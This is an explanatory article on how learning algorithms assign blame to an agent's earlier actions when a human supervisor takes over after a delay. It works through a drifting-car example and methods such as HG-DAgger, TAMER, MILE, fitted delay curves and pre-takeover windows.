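# Delayed human takeovers and the assignment of blame to an agent's earlier actions

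## Why a takeover comes after the mistake that caused it

A takeover, also called an intervention, is when a person supervising a robot, vehicle or software agent takes control from it or stops it. Takeovers prevent accidents, and engineers also use the recordings to train the next version of the agent. The agent acts many times a second, but the person needs time to notice that something has gone wrong and step in. The action that caused the trouble therefore appears earlier in the recording, among others that may have been harmless. This delay makes it harder to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later event, a problem called credit assignment.

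Large robotics projects now routinely collect such recordings. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a robot model that folds laundry and makes espresso, and part of its training data came from experts who took over by remote control to correct its mistakes. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, had two people supervise twelve robots at once. One walked the floor, watched the robots and called for takeovers, while the other steered them from a remote station.

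### A car that drifts for 22 steps

The software driving a car might make ten decisions a second. At each step, it receives a description of the *state* (the car's position in its lane, direction, speed and distance from the next obstacle) and outputs an *action*, here a steering angle and a speed. The rule that picks an action for each state is the *policy*, now usually a neural network.

At step 40 the policy turns the wheel slightly to the right for no good reason, then straightens it. The car now points two degrees off the lane's direction. At 10 metres a second, it drifts sideways about 3.5 centimetres per step. If the lane is 3 metres wide and the car 1.5, the car starts with 75 centimetres to spare on each side when centred.

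| Step | Seconds since the mistake | Distance off centre | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 cm | The policy steers wrongly |
| 50 | 1.0 | 35 cm | The policy holds the wheel straight |
| 61 | 2.1 | 73 cm | The policy's last action |
| 62 | 2.2 | 77 cm | The supervisor takes over and steers left |

Step 40 is the *decisive mistake*, the action without which nobody would have needed to take over. The *takeover delay* is 22 steps, or 2.2 seconds, which is ordinary for a driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives averages of 1.14 seconds for cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers and 2.72 seconds across the research literature. Those times are measured from a warning by the car, but there is no warning here.

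A program can learn from the recording in two main ways. Reinforcement learning uses a *reward*, a number that scores each step, and searches for the policy with the largest expected total. A *discount* factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 1 at step 62 counts as 0.99²², or about 0.80, at step 40. *Behaviour cloning* takes recorded pairs of state and action and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, without using a reward. It does this by maximising the average of log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. A cloned policy therefore tends to repeat whatever is in the recording, good or bad.

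### Learning from the human's actions only

Takeovers came into robot learning partly to remedy a well-known weakness of behaviour cloning, which is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the car into a state that the demonstrations hardly cover. The policy acts worse there, which leads to an even less familiar state. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addressed this by asking an expert for the right action in states that the half-trained policy had reached. At each step, a weighted random choice determined whether the expert or the policy controlled the car. This works if the expert is a computer program, but a human driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time feels something like lag in the controls, may overcorrect, and supplies worse examples.

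Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, replaced the coin toss with the driver's own judgement. (HG stands for "human-gated".) The driver has in mind a permitted set of states, those that look safe. A gate g equals 0 while the car is inside that set and 1 once it has left. The car then executes

g · (human's action) + (1 − g) · (policy's action),

which is simply a way of writing that one of them has full control at any time. When the car is back in a safe state, the driver returns control. After each round of driving, the algorithm adds to its training set only the steps with g = 1, and trains the next policy on the enlarged set. Everything the policy did on its own drops out.

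In the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, a car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions, followed by five rounds of training with about 2,000 more in each. On a real test car facing simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that five obstacle layouts are a limited test, but HG-DAgger also did best in their simulations.

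The method is still in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists human-gated takeover alongside systems that query an expert and systems in which the robot asks for help. Amin and colleagues adopted a form of it. In *SimPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of improving a trained robot model on seven simulated tasks. HG-DAgger had the highest average success rate, 82.14%, compared with 67.29% for the original model. Their corrections involved no human delay, however, because a program let each attempt fail, rewound the simulator to a saved earlier moment and demonstrated the rest of the task from there.

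Nobody can rewind a drive on a real road, and the HG-DAgger rule delays takeovers even in theory. Its gate responds to states, and a state can look safe just after a wrong action. At step 41, for example, the car is less than four centimetres off centre. A supervisor who reacted instantly, but considered the car safe while it was inside the lane, would still leave the policy in charge until about step 61. Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote that the method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger. That warning covers slow reactions but not the delay that comes from judging states.

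### Where the time goes

Part of the delay occurs before the supervisor can see a problem. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, point out that some small errors become apparent only as they add up. They model the supervisor as keeping a running sum of recent error and taking over when the sum passes an *intervention threshold*. A distracted or trusting supervisor has a higher threshold, so more error accumulates before the takeover. A single grave error can push the sum past the threshold immediately.

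*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving-simulator experiment that is the closest real counterpart to the drifting car. The automation steered the car into a bend, and at some point the software added a constant error to its rate of turn without alerting the driver. The car drifted towards the edge of the road until the driver pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. Drivers took longer to respond to milder errors. In roughly one in seven of the analysed trials, the driver had not taken over by the time the trial ended at 15 seconds, so a recording can contain a mild fault but no takeover.

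People who supervise robots also seem to respond to a trend. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for some 200,000 steps. They scored each state by how much future reward a well-trained policy could still expect from it. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which this score had stalled or fallen. Eight people is a small sample, and the score comes from the researchers' own reference policy. Still, when they built an artificial supervisor that steps in after stalled progress, it ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as the people did. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence because they had tuned the artificial supervisor on human data.

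Next, the picture has to reach the supervisor. This delay is negligible for someone sitting in the car, but not for a remote operator. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured two lags on a remotely driven car over commercial mobile networks: the screen lag, from an event in front of the camera to its appearance on the operator's screen, and the steering lag, from a movement of the operator's wheel to the same movement in the car. Together they averaged about half a second, or five steps for an agent that makes ten decisions a second, and the steering lag made up as much as 60% of the total. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports screen lags of mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer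 Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) describes robot-arm operators who notice an overshoot only after it has happened, because the video trails the robot. The team also reports that filters for smoothing control signals can add more than 200 milliseconds by themselves.

Both lags count towards the takeover delay if the log marks the takeover at the first human command that the car obeys. If the log marks it when the operator's hand moves, only the screen lag counts, and the car keeps drifting for a few steps after the logged takeover.

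Then the person has to notice, decide and move. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* divides a driver's response to a warning into perceiving it, processing it, understanding the situation, deciding, and moving hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. When a failure is silent, there is no warning to start this sequence. A floor operator with twelve robots to watch, as in the system of Zhai and colleagues, also can't look at all of them at once. In that system, the person who notices a problem isn't the one who steers, so a handover follows, although the software puts the robot on standby during it.

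With a remote supervisor, ten of the drifting car's 22 steps might pass before a drift of 35 centimetres stands out from ordinary wandering. Delay in the link might take another five, and deciding and turning the wheel the last seven, or 0.7 seconds. The split is invented, but it illustrates that reaction time in the usual sense can be only about a third of the delay.

People also wait on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 participants the same recorded runs of a robot exploring tunnels and let them step in once per run. Novices stepped in earliest. Intermediate and experienced participants gave the robot more time to recover, and one participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when it got stuck, since it sometimes freed itself. At ten decisions a second, that would be 100 to 200 steps. Only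 five participants counted as experienced, and a slow tunnel robot leaves more time to wait than a car at the edge of its lane. But Zhu and colleagues saw the same behavior in their driving simulations, where the expert sometimes waited to see whether the agent would recover from a mistake, and sometimes then took over too late to prevent a crash.

The lag of a given link may stay fairly steady, so an engineer can measure and subtract it. However, the time an error takes to become visible depends on the error, and how long a person deliberately waits depends on the person and how much they have come to trust the agent. As a policy improves, people may well take over later.

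### Three wrong readings of the recording

Suppose a learning program receives the car's recording with a single mark in it, at step 62.

The crudest rule assigns blame to the action just before the recorded takeover. At step 61 the car was 73 centimetres off centre and pointing outwards, and the policy held the wheel straight. That was a poor choice, but it came 21 steps after the mistaken turn at step 40. A policy that learned to correct only the later error would steer back at the edge of the lane but still make the earlier turn. Data from Teegavarapu and colleagues are evidence against the rule in general. Measured against the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good in states where people took over as in states where they did not. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that allows for some delay by treating a stretch of steps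 before each takeover as low-quality data. If the stretch is shorter than 22 steps, it still misses the mistake at step 40.

A second program might blame none of steps 0 to 61, because nobody objected while they were running. It would keep them all as good driving and clone them, including the wrong turn at step 40 and the 21 steps of drift after it. Zhai and colleagues say they cut up robot recordings before training because unedited ones can teach a policy to imitate avoidable failures.

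The third reading, used by HG-DAgger, ignores the policy's actions and copies only the human's actions after the takeover. This is safer because it keeps the policy's bad actions out of the training set, but the data it adds shows how to steer back from the edge of the lane. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that veers off its path and whose supervisor intervenes just before it hits a tree. The vehicle learns to dodge trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues also found that HG-DAgger performs worse as the delay grows. The method does start from ordinary expert driving, which ought to include plenty of cars in the middle of their lane, but the policy that went wrong at step 40 had already trained on that driving.

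The earliest takeover is not necessarily the best one. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fixed times for a programmed expert to take over from a simulated robot in a drawer-opening task, and trained each policy on the same number of expert actions. Success after training was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80. Much of the data from early takeovers showed movements the robot could already make. Late takeovers have a different drawback, because the demonstration begins only after the robot has left its intended course.

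### When, which, and what instead

Behind these readings lie three questions that are easy to run together, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

An engineer who knows that this supervisor usually needs about two seconds to take over can count back from the takeover at step 62 and place the mistake near step 42. This estimate is useful, but it doesn't identify the exact step. At nearby steps 38, 39 and 43, the agent steered as any driver would have with the car near the centre of a straight lane.

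The learner has to compare actions to single out step 40, and the comparison needs care. A firm correction at step 50 would also have prevented the takeover, so on a strict reading the steps of drift share the blame. Step 40 is called the decisive mistake because it created the problem that the later steps failed to correct. Sometimes no single step is decisive. If a robot arm fumbles for five seconds and its supervisor loses patience, the fault may lie in the whole stretch, but a method designed to blame one step will still select one.

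The supervisor's correction does not show what the agent should have done earlier. At step 62 the supervisor steered left, but the same action at step 40, where the car was still centred and pointing straight ahead, would have sent it towards the other side of the lane. The right action at step 40 was to hold the wheel still, and the recording contains no human demonstration of it because the human was not driving then. Even at step 62 the supervisor's choice is only a guide, because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often worse than what a well-trained policy would have done in the same state.

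## Estimating the delay between mistake and takeover

To search the right part of a recording, an engineer needs to estimate how long before the takeover the mistake happened. The simplest estimate is a constant. If people usually take over d steps after a mistake, the engineer blames a takeover at step T on the action at step T − d. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) includes a learning algorithm that uses a constant delay. A trainer scores an agent as it acts, and the algorithm assigns each score to the state and action from two steps earlier.

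A constant delay estimate works for a steady network lag but is unreliable for human delays, which vary. Counting back two seconds from the takeover comes within 0.2 seconds of the drifting car's mistake, but the same rule assigns no blame to the wrong turn at step 40.

### Spreading one signal over several actions

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, replaced the constant with a range of possible delays. In their method, TAMER, a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these signals and picks the action with the best prediction. If it acts several times a second, nobody can press a key for each action separately. Knox and Stone therefore describe the delay with a probability density f(x), a curve whose area between two times is the probability that the delay falls between them.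 An action that began b seconds before the signal and ended a seconds before it gets the credit

c = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx.

The credits of all the candidate actions add up to 1. The curve is always zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that no trainer can respond faster.

One of their test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the density was uniform, meaning flat, between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Suppose a disapproving signal, worth −1, arrives just as an action ends:

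| Time before the signal | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s (the latest action) | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.375 |

The program multiplies each action's numerical description by that action's credit and adds the results. It compares its prediction for this sum with the −1 it received, and shifts its weights to reduce the error. If each action has a single weight, all weights start at zero and the step size is 0.2, the new weights are 0, −0.05, −0.075 and −0.075, so one signal leaves a little blame on three actions. After many signals, a bad action should stand out because it repeatedly precedes disapproval, while the actions around it vary and sometimes earn approval. Knox and Stone assume that each signal is about a single action. They concede that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread out anyway.

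They plot a gamma distribution as an example of a more realistic curve. It is a lopsided hump with a long tail towards longer delays. Its shape parameter is 2 and its scale is 0.28 seconds, which gives a mean of 0.56 seconds. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), by other researchers, adopts the same parameters for spoken feedback.

They would work badly for the drifting car. Under this curve, step 59 gets 13% of the blame for the takeover at step 62, while step 40 gets only 0.13%. The curve fits someone who reacts to an event that is obvious as soon as it happens. Knox and Stone leave tasks where actions have delayed results for future work.

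*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a much wider range. Its agent learned to play an Atari bowling game from screen images with 15 minutes of human feedback, and the paper assumed that the delay was uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 4 seconds. For the car, this range covers steps 22 to 59 and assigns each step 2.6% of the blame. Step 40 is now included, but it gets the same share as each of the 37 other steps.

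Deep TAMER also changed how a signal updates the model. For each action in the range, the program minimises

w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where h is the human's signal, Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted signal for action a in state s, and w is the action's credit. Every action in the range now moves towards the full −1, and w controls only how strongly. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes another option, which gives each action a target equal to the credit-weighted sum of the signals that followed it.

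The choice matters more for takeovers than for key presses, because takeovers are always negative feedback. If every signal is −1, Deep TAMER's loss falls to zero once the network predicts −1 for everything, and the predictions no longer favour any action. Original TAMER has the same weakness. It makes no update when the trainer is silent, since a silent trainer may have stopped watching. A learner whose only feedback is takeovers needs some way to use the long stretches without one.

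### When the chance of a takeover depends on the action

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, get this contrast by modelling the supervisor's decision at every step, including the decision to leave the robot alone. They assume that the supervisor has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so relies on an expectation of what the robot will do. If the supervisor's own choice in state s would be action a_h, the chance of a takeover is

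P(takeover) = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c ).

Here Q(s, a) is the Q-value, the discounted sum of future rewards expected after taking action a in state s. E[Q(s, a_r)] is its average over the actions the supervisor expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, −3 becomes 0.1%, 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The full model also averages over the different actions the supervisor might choose.

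Suppose c = 3 for the drifting car. At step 40, the supervisor would hold the wheel straight and expects the policy to do the same, so the two Q-values are equal and the chance of a takeover is 0.1%. By step 60, steering left might be worth 4 more than carrying on, which raises the chance to 84%.

The true Q-values are unknown, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose an action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Differences between Q-values then equal differences between log probabilities, so the program can work with policies alone. It trains one neural network to represent the supervisor's policy and another to represent what the supervisor expects the robot to do, adjusting both until the predicted takeovers match the recorded ones. The first network becomes the robot's new policy.

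An engineer can convert these step-by-step chances into a distribution of delays. If p_j is the chance of a takeover at step j when none has happened yet, the chance that the first one comes d steps after a mistake at step m is

p_{m+d} · (1 − p_m)(1 − p_{m+1}) ⋯ (1 − p_{m+d−1}).

If the gap between the two Q-values grows by 0.2 per step after the mistake, half of all takeovers come within 11 steps. If it grows by 0.1 per step, half come within 19 steps. Takeovers therefore come sooner after a serious error than after a mild one, as Mole and colleagues observed with real drivers, whereas TAMER applies the same curve to both.

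Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole in a box. It predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained directly on earlier takeovers, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. But it bases each prediction on the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it cannot fully capture people who wait to see how a failure develops. In their simulated arm tasks, they included the three previous time steps in the state. For the car, three steps would cover 0.3 seconds. Zhu and colleagues' supervisor looks further back, adding up recent errors until they pass a threshold.

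### What published reaction times measure

All these models need numbers. Driving research offers the most, but nearly all of those come from timing drivers' responses to an alarm. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues quote an average of 2.72 seconds from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues.

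Reports to California's motor vehicle department contain reaction times for test drivers in experimental automated cars. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) summarises the figures for 2015 to 2017. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), participants knew in advance what would happen and what they had to do.

| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
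|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis, from Liang and colleagues | The car asks the driver to take over | First deliberate input | Average 2.72 s; study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
| 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, from Liang and colleagues | The car asks the driver to take over | First deliberate input | Average 1.14 s; manufacturer averages from 0.83 to 3.10 s |
| California test drivers, from *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* | An alert reports a technical failure | The driver assumes manual control | Average 0.83 to 0.87 s |
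| Virtual-reality drivers, from *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* | An accident appears ahead, or a warning comes on | The driver pulls a trigger behind the wheel | Average 2.63 s |
| Simulator drivers, from Mole and colleagues | The steering develops a fault, with no alert | The driver pulls a paddle | Longer for milder faults; no takeover within 15 s in about one trial in seven |

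Only the delay in the last row is measured from the fault itself. With an alarm, the supervisor doesn't have to notice the problem or decide when to act, but the drifting car gave no alarm. Counting back 0.85 seconds from its takeover leads to around step 53, when the drift was already well under way.

Takeover times also vary considerably around the average. Liang and colleagues note that the distribution is usually right-skewed, with mostly short times and a few very long ones. Conditions affect the delay too. In one experiment they tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, a difference of about nine steps for an agent that makes ten decisions a second.

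Takeovers are harder to time when no alarm prompts them. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. Because they had no takeover request to time from, they aligned the recordings to the moment the driver-assistance system logged that it had switched off. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before that moment. An estimate of the delay should therefore end at the first human input rather than at the log entry.

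Wang and Zhou also had to discard most of their recordings, keeping 6,206 takeovers (38%) after they removed unclear cases and those where the driver just wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Many takeovers follow no mistake, and an engineer who includes them will estimate a delay from an error that never happened.

There are fewer measurements for supervised robots. Liu and colleagues measured a delay of about two seconds with robot arms. Provost and colleagues' remotely driven car had a half-second lag, but that covers only the communication link. The long waits in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study were deliberate.

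### Takeovers that follow a lack of progress

A model like MILE would be in trouble if people did not respond to the robot's current action, and Teegavarapu and colleagues have evidence that they mostly respond to something else. Their eight participants tended to take over after stalled progress, not after especially poor actions, and the researchers turned this finding into a rule. Let V(s_t) be the value of the state at step t, the future reward that a well-trained policy could expect from there. The chance of a takeover is

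α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The supervisor compares the present with k steps ago and is likely to step in if the gain is below δ. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 32 steps and kept the combination of k and δ that best predicted recorded takeovers. They then tested three rules on data they had held back:

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Flagged steps that had a takeover | Takeovers that the rule flagged |
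|---|---|---|
| Guess at random, at the participants' own rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Poor actions help somewhat in predicting takeovers, but these figures imply that the current-action rule flagged about a third of all steps and caught fewer than half of the takeovers. The progress rule caught more while flagging about 29% of steps. It was still wrong for more than four out of five steps it flagged, so progress only partly explains when people take over.

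The result may also reflect the instructions participants received. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe participants as stepping in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions used those terms, the study would tend to find that takeovers follow poor progress. Still, the pattern held for every participant, and Wang and Zhou found something similar on the road. Drivers following another car were more likely to switch off the system when, over about a second, it had closed the gap faster than a model of human driving would have.

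The main difficulty for a model that uses only the present step is how to interpret the absence of a takeover. MILE treats each step without a takeover as a sign that the robot's behaviour was good enough. If people wait for progress to stall before taking over, the early steps of a failure also pass without a takeover, so MILE would count the drifting car's wrong turn and most of its drift as acceptable driving. However, Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test MILE itself as a predictor, and MILE's formula could accommodate their finding if the supervisor's expectation of the robot depended on the last few seconds, so that watching the robot fumble lowered what the supervisor expected next.

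The progress rule also adds its own delay. Suppose the car's value is 1 in the middle of the lane and falls evenly to 0 at 75 centimetres off centre. A drift of 3.5 centimetres per step then lowers the value by 0.047 per step. With k = 10 and δ = −0.3, the rule first predicts a takeover at step 47, not counting reaction time. If the car drifts half as fast, the value falls by at most 0.23 over ten steps, so the rule never predicts a takeover. That is unrealistic for a car about to leave its lane, but it resembles how some of Mole and colleagues' drivers let mild faults pass for 15 seconds.

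Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, looked more closely at what prompts people to step in. They used recordings of 120 participants watching a robot arm put shaped blocks into matching holes. The arm was sometimes given a deliberately wrong or slightly misplaced target. Participants could grab the arm at any time, and did so in nearly half of the 7,435 episodes. The researchers described each motion with seven features, including how efficient the path was, whether the arm was heading straight for the goal, how steady its direction was, and how easy it was to tell from the motion where the arm was going. A neural network then predicted the probability, at each moment, that the person would already have stepped in.

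The network predicted corrections better with all seven features than with path efficiency alone, the usual choice in earlier models. To see which features mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time. Removing either path efficiency or the straight-to-goal feature worsened predictions for many corrections in the later part of the motion. Removing the distance to the goal improved most predictions. People may pay more attention to how a robot moves than to how far it still has to go, although the network could also have been overfitting to distance.

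Wang and colleagues conclude that the decision to step in depends on the history of the motion as well as its current state. Their main comparison is weak evidence for this, because the efficiency-only network also received the whole history of its one feature. The comparison does show that several aspects of a motion matter together. The study also doesn't provide a delay that could be used in a model. It measures time from when the robot begins to move, and a robot heading for the wrong hole may have been wrong from the start.

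### Measuring one's own delay

An engineer can use published delays to choose a starting range, but the people, the task and the kinds of error differ too much for the engineer to copy a single number. The most direct way to measure a delay is to plant errors at known times, as Mole and colleagues did with their steering fault. A program makes the agent do something wrong at a random time, and the engineer records how long the supervisor takes to make the first input.

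A planted error usually has to persist for a while, because a good policy may correct a single wrong action before anyone notices. A real vehicle also needs an automatic stop as a backup. The planted errors should resemble the agent's own and range from mild to severe. They should also be rare, because a supervisor who expects one every minute will watch more closely than usual, and the measured delay will be too short.

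Trials without a takeover need to stay in the data. If a recording ends after 15 seconds without a takeover, the delay is longer than 15 seconds, and the fit should include the probability of a delay that long. Suppose a supervisor responds to 18 planted errors after an average of 2 seconds and does not respond to three others within the 15 seconds recorded. Dropping the three gives a mean of 2 seconds. Under an exponential distribution, the simplest for waiting times, the best estimate is the total time waited divided by the number of takeovers, which is 81 / 18 = 4.5 seconds. The true mean depends on the shape of the distribution, and the supervisor may never have noticed some errors, however long the recording. In that case it is better to estimate a separate probability of missing an error than to treat the misses as very long delays.

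Planted errors cover only the failures that the engineer thought of. For other failures, the engineer can replay real takeovers to the supervisor and ask when the agent first went wrong. Memory and hindsight can distort the answers, and people may mark when an error became visible to them rather than when it began. The engineer can check for this by mixing planted errors into the replays. If a supervisor marks the planted errors 0.4 seconds late on average, the marks on real errors are probably late by a similar amount.

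Once the engineer has collected enough delays, they can fit a curve for each person and task. A gamma distribution is a reasonable choice because it excludes negative delays and is right-skewed. If the delays have mean m and variance v, and no errors were missed, a quick fit sets the shape to m²/v and the scale to v/m. For a new supervisor with only a few takeovers, the curve for the whole group is safer than an individual one.

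These curves go out of date. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* reports that researchers expect test drivers to react more slowly as they come to trust the car. But Wang and colleagues' correction-timing paper describes an earlier experiment in which people stepped in sooner when the robot seemed more competent, sometimes unnecessarily. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which presents the COACH method, likewise allows for feedback that changes with the agent's current policy. An engineer therefore can't assume that the delay will grow or shrink. Planting a few errors in every round of data collection would show which way it is moving. If many more than one in twenty of the new delays are longer than the old curve's 95th percentile, the curve needs refitting.

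### An illustrative delay curve

Suppose this procedure gives a mean delay of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. The shape is then 2²/1² = 4 and the scale 1²/2 = 0.5 seconds, and the density is

f(x) = (8/3) · x³ · e^(−2x), with x in seconds.

These numbers are invented, though the mean is in line with several of the measurements above. The curve peaks at 1.5 seconds. For the car's takeover at step 62, it divides the blame as follows:

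| Time before the takeover | Steps | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | 57 to 61 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 52 to 56 | 12.4% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 s | 47 to 51 | 21.0% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 s | 42 to 46 | 21.4% |
| 2.0 to 2.5 s | 37 to 41 | 16.8% |
| 2.5 to 3.0 s | 32 to 36 | 11.4% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 s | 22 to 31 | 10.9% |
| More than 4.0 s | 21 and earlier | 4.2% |

Step 40 alone gets 3.6% of the blame, compared with 0.13% under the curve from Knox and Stone. The last action before the takeover, at step 61, gets less than 0.01%. The curve used here also works better than a fixed lag when the takeover is unusually slow. A mistake at step 32, three seconds before the takeover, would still get 1.9%, whereas a fixed lag of two seconds would assign it no blame.

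Steps 46 and 47 get the largest shares of the blame, 4.5% each, although the policy was only holding the wheel straight at the time. The curve depends on timing alone and treats every step as equally likely to contain a mistake. The middle 90% of delays run from 0.7 to 3.9 seconds, so more than 30 of the car's actions could plausibly be the mistake.

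## Choosing which actions before a takeover to mark or discard

The delay curve spreads blame over too many actions to identify the drifting car's mistake. The simplest remedy is to treat as suspect every agent action in the *pre-takeover window*, a stretch of fixed length before each takeover. An engineer must decide how long the window should be, whether to drop, down-weight or penalise the actions inside it, and what to assume about the actions outside it.

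### How long the window should be

When the human takes over the car at step 62, a window of 15 actions covers steps 47 to 61 and misses the wrong turn at step 40. A window of 30 covers steps 32 to 61, which include eight steps of good driving, the wrong turn and the 21 steps of drift after it.

For many takeovers, the answer depends on the distribution of delays. A window of L seconds contains the mistake whenever the delay is at most L. Under the illustrative gamma curve with a mean of 2 seconds, the probability of this is

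F(L) = 1 − e^(−2L) · (1 + 2L + 2L² + (4/3)L³).

At ten actions a second, the window holds 10L actions, and at most one of them is the decisive mistake. The average share of marked actions that are decisive mistakes is therefore F(L) / (10L).

| Window | Actions marked per takeover | Mistakes inside the window | Marked actions that are the decisive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 15 | 35% | 2.4% |
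| 2 s | 20 | 57% | 2.8% |
| 3 s | 30 | 85% | 2.8% |
| 4 s | 40 | 96% | 2.4% |
| 5 s | 50 | 99% | 2.0% |

Under this curve, the last column stays below 3% for every window length. Lengthening the window from 2 to 4 seconds catches 39 more mistakes per 100 takeovers and marks 2,000 more actions. A fifth second catches only three more mistakes and marks another 1,000 actions, so there is little reason to go beyond 4 seconds here.

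Under this curve, a window as long as the average delay misses 43% of mistakes. Liu and colleagues used the average delay to set the window for Sirius, their system for training robot arms from takeovers. Their operator took about 2 seconds on average to react, or roughly 15 robot actions, so they set the window to 15 actions. How many mistakes that window missed depends on how much the operator's delays varied.

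A 15-frame window also covers different lengths of time on different machines. It lasted 2 seconds on their arm but would last 1.5 seconds on the car, so an engineer who borrows a window should convert it to seconds first. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), a system for correcting robots during household tasks, also labels the 15 frames before each takeover.

Other recent methods avoid a short fixed window. Zhu and colleagues argue that long delays require a much larger window, and illustrate their method with one of 30 steps. They also ask the supervisor afterwards how late each takeover was. Korkmaz and Bıyık use step-by-step probabilities instead of a window.

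Long windows cover much of a run when takeovers are frequent. In a later version of the Sirius study, Liu and colleagues had 12 people supervise a simulated arm that fitted a nut onto a post. An average run lasted 186 steps and had 2.8 takeovers. Windows of 15 steps would mark up to 42 steps of such a run, or 23%, and windows of 40 steps would mark up to 60%. Individual supervisors' averages ranged from 1.8 to 5.2 takeovers per run, so discarding the same window would remove far more data from some supervisors' recordings than from others'. A window that reaches back to an earlier takeover should stop there, since the human's actions are not under suspicion.

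A mistake that never leads to a takeover falls outside every window. Mole and colleagues' drivers missed about one steering fault in seven. If supervisors miss mistakes at that rate, a 3-second window contains 73% of all mistakes instead of 85%.

### Penalising the actions in the window

A program can use the actions in the window as examples of what not to do. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed such a method in *Learning from Interventions* and developed it further in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They assume that the supervisor considers some combinations of state and action good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves. Steps without a takeover then give the learner examples of acceptable actions to contrast with the bad ones.

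The program learns a cost function C(s, a), in which a higher number means a worse action, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Each part of a recording puts a constraint on the costs. Because a program cannot always satisfy every constraint, it minimises a penalty for breaking them:

| Part of the recording | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions before the window | C(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, C(s, a) − B) |
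| Agent's actions in the window | C(s, a) > B | max(0, B − C(s, a)) |
| Human's actions after the takeover | C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, C(s, a) − C(s, a′)) |

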